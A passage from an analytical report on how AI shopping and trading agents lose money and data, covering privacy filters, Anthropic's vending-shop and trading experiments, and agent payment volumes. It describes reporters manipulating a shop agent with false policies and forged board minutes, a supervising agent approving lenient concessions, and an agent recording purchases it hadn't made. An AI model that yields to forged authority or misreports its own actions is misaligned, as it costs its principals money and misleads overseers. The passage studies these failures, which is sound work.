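A filter on the agent's messages covers more than payment rules do, but it doesn't guarantee a maximum loss. Ogundoyin and Ikram's filter checks whether each recipient may see a piece of information. It reduced unauthorized disclosure from 96.7% to 29.25% while keeping 94.1% of the permitted disclosures. Nearly all the remaining leaks occurred because the filter failed to recognize the information.

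*PlanTwin* (2026) comes closest to a spending cap for data. Its software gives each type of information a weight, keeps a running total for each item it protects, and blocks any release that would exceed a threshold. Suppose a principal gives the user's city a weight of 2, occupation 3 and date of birth 5, with a threshold of 6. The agent can disclose the city and occupation but not the date of birth as well. This limits the total weight disclosed, but *PlanTwin* doesn't claim a full mathematical guarantee about what someone could infer.

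Differential privacy provides such a guarantee when a system releases statistics about many people. According to *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, researchers haven't yet worked out how to track its privacy budget across an agent's whole session. Differential privacy would also be a poor fit for a shopping agent that has to give one exact delivery address.

The surest limit is to withhold facts from the agent, since it can't disclose what it doesn't know. Withholding facts the task doesn't need can be done without hurting the agent's performance. Roh and colleagues found that removing irrelevant information before the agent started improved task success by up to 17.9%. The customer description in Alavi and Nozari's experiment is harder to remove because the agent uses it to choose suitable headphones. Alavi and Nozari suggest hiding the customer behind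 an intermediary or rotating profiles, but both lose some personalization.

Limits on contract terms can also be true bounds. A principal might allow no automatic renewals, no exclusivity and no contract longer than a month. A verifier can enforce these limits only if the merchant states the terms in a form that software can check, and the AP2 constraints described earlier don't include contract length. Limits on single contracts also don't stop a principal from gradually coming to depend on one supplier. That would need a cumulative rule, such as buying no more than 40% of supplies from one firm. Thoughtworks recommends checking both individual actions and their combined effect, with extra verification for new suppliers and long contracts.

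### Which losses developers will notice

If a spending cap leaves exploiters little money to take, they may look for something else, such as personal information. For example, an agent might demand a $5 discount before telling one shop its principal's occupation, then tell the next shop for nothing. That agent would be a target even with a $4 cap on fees. Selection pressure could therefore shift toward agents that treat unpriced resources consistently. This is an inference, and it depends on someone measuring losses of these resources and having a reason to reduce them.

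Computing is the easiest case. If users pay a flat subscription, the agent's provider pays for the tokens and so bears the whole loss. If a million users each made thirty free swaps, the provider would pay about $7 million at the price used above. It would see this loss on its bill and could reduce it with a token budget or better training. Users' attention is a somewhat harder case, but a provider can count approval requests and see when users turn them off.

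Data losses mostly fall on users, who may never learn why a seller offered them a higher price. *PrivacyFlow* found that most leaks happen on steps where the agent completes its task, so ordinary tests may miss them too. Selecting agents for task success could even make them less private. Sharma and colleagues found that models that shared more of the necessary information also leaked more unnecessary information, though Roh and colleagues' result suggests that developers can sometimes improve both.

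Selecting agents by money alone may favor those that cause losses the payment rules do not count. An agent that gets a $5 discount by revealing its principal's salary will score higher than one that keeps the salary private. Such selection also favors profitable lies, which can damage the principal's reputation.

Developers could measure some of these losses in simulations. Liu's benchmark plants distinctive values, such as an account balance, and checks whether they appear in the agent's messages. Alavi and Nozari's method could catch less obvious leaks by having another model guess the principal's limit from the conversation. If developers subtract points for each leak, the agent can learn to protect data that no payment rule covers. But developers would have to decide how many dollars each fact is worth, and the agent would be only as consistent about privacy as they were in setting those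 values.

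## What deployed agents and payment systems show

Anthropic has studied losses of real money in two experiments. In one, an agent ran a small shop, and in the other, agents traded people's belongings. Most of the customers and traders were Anthropic employees, so the experiments are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

### A shop that gave away its stock

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a shop that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had a starting balance, instructions to make a profit, and a warning that it would go bankrupt if the balance fell below zero. The balance was a looser cap than a limit on gross purchases, because each sale added to it. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Andon Labs restocked the shelves and acted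 as the wholesaler.

Claudius lost money, most steeply when it bought a batch of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. It also ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, and for a time it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. Customers talked it into giving discounts and giving away items, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube.

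Most of these mistakes can be explained without inconsistent preferences, though the discounts may be an exception. When an employee pointed out that nearly all the customers qualified for the 25% staff discount, Claudius announced a plan to drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It may have weighed profit against pleasing customers differently from one conversation to the next, as Grace's gym assistant did. But it may instead have consistently put pleasing customers ahead of profit, or lost track of its plan. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful made it too willing to agree, and says memory was a substantial problem.

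### Reporters against the shopkeeper

In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal hosted Claudius in its newsroom for three weeks, as Joanna Stern described in a column republished by To Vima. One reporter spent hours and more than 140 messages persuading the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, after which it announced a day of free goods. A colleague then invented a company rule that required it to stop charging, and all prices fell to zero. The agent also approved buying a PlayStation 5, a live fish and wine, and gave them away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red, though the newsroom returned the PlayStation.

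Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine* (2025) says the agent started with $1,000 and could make purchases of up to $80 each without approval. The PlayStation 5 it bought costs several hundred dollars, so either a person approved the purchase or the $80 limit failed. If the shop lost more than $1,000, its starting balance wasn't a firm cap, but this is uncertain because Slashdot's headline puts the loss in the hundreds.

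The cause is clearer. The reporters lied to the agent, and as Bales points out, lying can work on a perfectly coherent agent too. It also took much less effort than a money pump, because one false claim about company policy made everything free and the reporters didn't have to find a cycle in the agent's preferences.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic had by then revised the shop. Its second report, *Project Vend* (December 2025), covers the newer models Claude Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item and could collect payment before placing an order. It had no access to a payment interface, so a person checked every purchase. Anthropic thinks one of the most effective changes was a simple procedure that required the agent to research the price and delivery time before quoting either.

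Weeks with losses became rare. It is hard to tell which change caused this, because Anthropic replaced the model, the tools and the instructions over the same period. Its employees had also begun to tire of asking for discounts.

Anthropic responded to the losses mostly by making changes around the model. It used newer general-purpose models and corrected the remaining problems with tools, instructions and checks, rather than training a model to run a shop. This is what we would expect from the earlier comparison of a $50,000 check with $500,000 of retraining. Anthropic's first report does suggest that developers might later change the model itself, by training it to run a business with rewards that discourage selling at a loss.

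A supervising agent was less successful. Anthropic gave Claudius a chief executive called Seymour Cash, which had to approve its financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A 25% discount on a $20 item costs the shop $5, while a full refund costs $20, so restricting discounts may have led to more expensive concessions. Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. An approver gives little protection if it makes the same mistakes as the agent it reviews, and Anthropic notes that both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many of its blind spots.

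The two agents also nearly agreed to a contract that wouldn't have counted against a spending cap. An engineer asked about buying a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour suggested 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. The shop would pay the difference if the market price was higher, and the engineer would pay it if the price was lower. Nothing was due on signing, but if the price had doubled, the shop would have owed $260. Another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures, and the agents dropped the plan.

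In the newsroom, the revised version held firm for a while. Then a reporter produced forged board minutes that suspended Seymour's authority, both agents accepted them, and everything in the shop was free again. So the changes had made the shop better at dealing with honest customers, but a determined one could still deceive it. This is close to Bales's prediction that systems will improve mainly in the situations they are likely to encounter.

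Agents have since shown some signs of progress. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Andon Labs' chief executive, Lukas Petersson, now doubts that people could run the machine much better, though he gave no profit figures and his company's business is AI-run shops. Before a conference in June 2026, about 25 Fortune journalists tested another Andon Labs agent, Vendo, which had to buy supplies for the event. Vendo rejected a forged letter on hotel letterhead, but it lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and ordered everything the night before the event.

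The amounts at stake have also grown. Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store* reports that Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna a store in San Francisco, with a $100,000 limit for creating and stocking it. Less than two weeks after the opening, KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* described large unnecessary orders. The store also has a three-year lease, and Andon Labs guarantees its employees' pay. If those costs fall outside the $100,000 limit, Andon Labs could lose more than that amount.

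### Trading with $100 each

In December 2025, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) gave 69 employees a budget of $100 each and had Claude interview them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then posted offers and haggled with each other on Slack for a week without consulting them. Afterwards, the employees exchanged the goods in person and received their $100, plus what their agents had earned and minus what they had spent.

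Agents trading for Anthropic employees made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. None of the losses Anthropic describes came from an agent exceeding its budget, though Anthropic doesn't say whether software enforced the limit. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The agent probably didn't know he had one, because the interviews with employees took less than ten minutes. Payment rules that check the price, seller and type of product could still have allowed the purchase.

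Another agent announced that it could spend up to $100 on a bicycle. The seller asked for about $75 and settled for $65. In Liu's simulated negotiations, an opponent who learned the limit would have demanded all of it. Anthropic says it didn't design this market to be especially competitive, and sellers may have bargained less aggressively because they were trading with colleagues.

Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, and only one run led to real exchanges. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. This random assignment makes the comparison between models much more reliable than one between customers who choose their own agents.

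Opus users completed about two more deals each than users of the weaker model. When an item sold more than once across the runs, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for it on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. The average participant in the real run made 2.7 purchases and 2.7 sales. At that rate, having the weaker model would have cost a participant about $14 in worse prices, not counting missed deals.

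The instructions agents received mattered less than the model they ran on. Agents told to bargain hard didn't get significantly better prices or sell significantly more items. A principal who wants to lose less may therefore do better to change models than to write stricter instructions.

These gaps are weak evidence about coherence, since a model can have consistent preferences and still haggle badly. Whatever a participant lost through a bad bargain went to another participant.

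### Who learns from a bounded loss

After the trading, participants rated deals for fairness on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Participants also ranked their results from the four runs. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

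Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. The ranking is weaker evidence for this than the fairness ratings, because with only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant. Even if 61% of all users preferred Opus, as in this sample, a group that small would usually not produce a significant result. A preference of that size could still lead more people to choose the better model over time.

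But the participants could compare four sets of results for the same belongings, whereas a real customer would see only one. If people barely notice a difference of about $14 when the alternatives are side by side, they are unlikely to notice a few $2 swap fees, so their choice of agent will put little pressure on developers to remove those fees.

The agents didn't learn much from their losses either. Claudius started offering discounts again after agreeing to stop, so a developer had to make any lasting change.

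Anthropic learned from its vending machine losses, although a loss of around $1,000 couldn't by itself justify months of work. The company treated the losses as information about what might happen when agents handle much larger sums. If other providers think the same way, capping each loss at a small amount will reduce their incentive to fix problems much less than the earlier formula implies, because the formula counts only the money that a fix would save today.

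Anthropic was probably unusually well placed to learn from both experiments, because it ran them to study how agents behave and had records of the agents' conversations. A provider that sees only completed payments from satisfied customers would have much less reason to investigate.

### How much money agents move

Visa distinguishes agents that shop for people, usually by card, from software that makes tiny payments for data or computing. The tiny payments are easier to measure because those made through x402 appear on public blockchains. Card networks have mostly announced who is taking part. For example, Dune, a blockchain data company, reports that more than 20 European banks were piloting Visa CLI during its beta test, but that number doesn't show how much agents spent.

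The table gives measured totals for two of these payment systems. The averages come from dividing the value by the number of payments.

| Source | What it counted | Payments | Value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRM Labs | x402 on three blockchains, May 2025 to September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | 26 cents |
| Visa and Artemis | x402 without identified test and sham payments, May 2025 to April 2026 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | 14 cents |
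| Visa and Artemis | Machine Payments Protocol, first few weeks from March 2026 | 115,000 | $25,000 | 22 cents |

Visa describes the average payment on both systems as a fraction of a cent, which doesn't match its own totals. Most payments are still very small. wallstreet-online's *KI-Agenten wickeln 138 Millionen Krypto-Transaktionen ab* reports that Chainalysis, another analytics company, counted more than 138 million x402 payments on the blockchain Base, over 87% of them for ten cents or less.

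Much of this activity doesn't come from AI agents. An ordinary script can make the same payments, as Hodge (2026) explains in *Who's Actually Paying?*, a TRM Labs analysis. Hodge first removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk payments from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. He then applied two tests for agents. The looser test accepted any payer whose payments varied in size and averaged less than a dollar. The stricter test also required that the pattern last for months and that the payer had either registered as an agent or paid more than one seller.

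Agents account for 0.6% to 7.5% of the $25.6 million under the tests, or about $150,000 to $1.9 million over sixteen months. Hodge estimates that agents move $5,000 to $11,000 a month. He may be missing some agent payments, because an agent that always buys from one service at one price looks like a script.

With so little money moving, hardly anyone has a reason to build a money pump for these agents. A pump that took 2% of $11,000 a month would earn $220. Even if the looser test is right and agents move about $120,000 a month, it would earn only $2,400. An agent that has operated on x402 for a year without being exploited may therefore be incoherent but not worth exploiting. Its record is also not evidence that its cap protected it.

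Growth could change this, but the trend is unclear. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* reports that monthly value fell from $5.15 million in November 2025 to $1.19 million in May 2026. iProUP's *Agentes de IA empiezan a mover millones con criptomonedas* (2026) gives $24 million for 30 days in July, nearly half the total Hodge counted over sixteen months, so the two probably measured different things. It also quotes a forecast from Yat Siu, co-founder of the blockchain company Animoca Brands, that up to 100 billion agents could be transacting in the coming years, a number the measured data don't come close to supporting.

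Human approval is also impractical for payments of a few cents. If a person needs 20 seconds to approve a one-cent payment, their time is worth more than the payment. Users rely instead on the balance in the agent's wallet, which limits the loss until someone refills it. *Yapay zekanın kripto ödemeleri 138 milyonu aştı* reports that Chainalysis found refills to be common among wallets that paid on at least two days. Of those first funded in the second quarter of 2026, 89.3% received more money within 30 days, up from 70.6% of those first funded in the third quarter of 2025. Chainalysis takes this as a sign of continuing use. But if owners refill wallets without checking where the last deposit went, a $20 balance renewed each month allows a loss of $240 a year.

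### Caps and causes, case by case

| Case | Limit | Did it hold? | Main cause of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's shop, first phase | Starting balance | Not reported | Plain error and persuasion, with shifting preferences possible |
| Anthropic's shop, second phase | Human check on every purchase | No failure reported | Persuasion and an overly lenient supervisor |
| Wall Street Journal newsroom | $1,000 balance and $80 per purchase | Doubtful | Manipulation |
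| Vendo's lost orders | Not reported | Not reported | Plain error |
| Luna's unnecessary orders | $100,000 for setting up and stocking the store | Not reported | Probably plain error |
| Duplicate snowboard | $100 budget | No overspending reported | Missing information |

None of these cases clearly involves a money pump. Claudius's return to discounts comes closest, but nobody led the agent through a series of trades back to where it began. The 63 budget overruns that Khan collected involve computing bills, which are a different kind of loss.

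These few cases can't show that agents lose less money to inconsistent preferences than to error or manipulation. Journalists are more likely to report a free PlayStation than a cycle of $2 swaps, which looks like ordinary shopping. Testers also had easier ways to get free goods than finding a cycle in an agent's preferences.

Payment records can't fill this gap because they don't include the agent's reasons. Hodge's figures can't reliably separate agents from scripts, let alone sort their losses by cause. To identify a money pump, a researcher would need to know what the agent owned before each trade, which offers it refused and what its principal wanted. Project Deal recorded much of this through its interviews and negotiations. A repeat could include a seller who offers circular swaps for a small fee, and count how many agents pay to get back what they started with.
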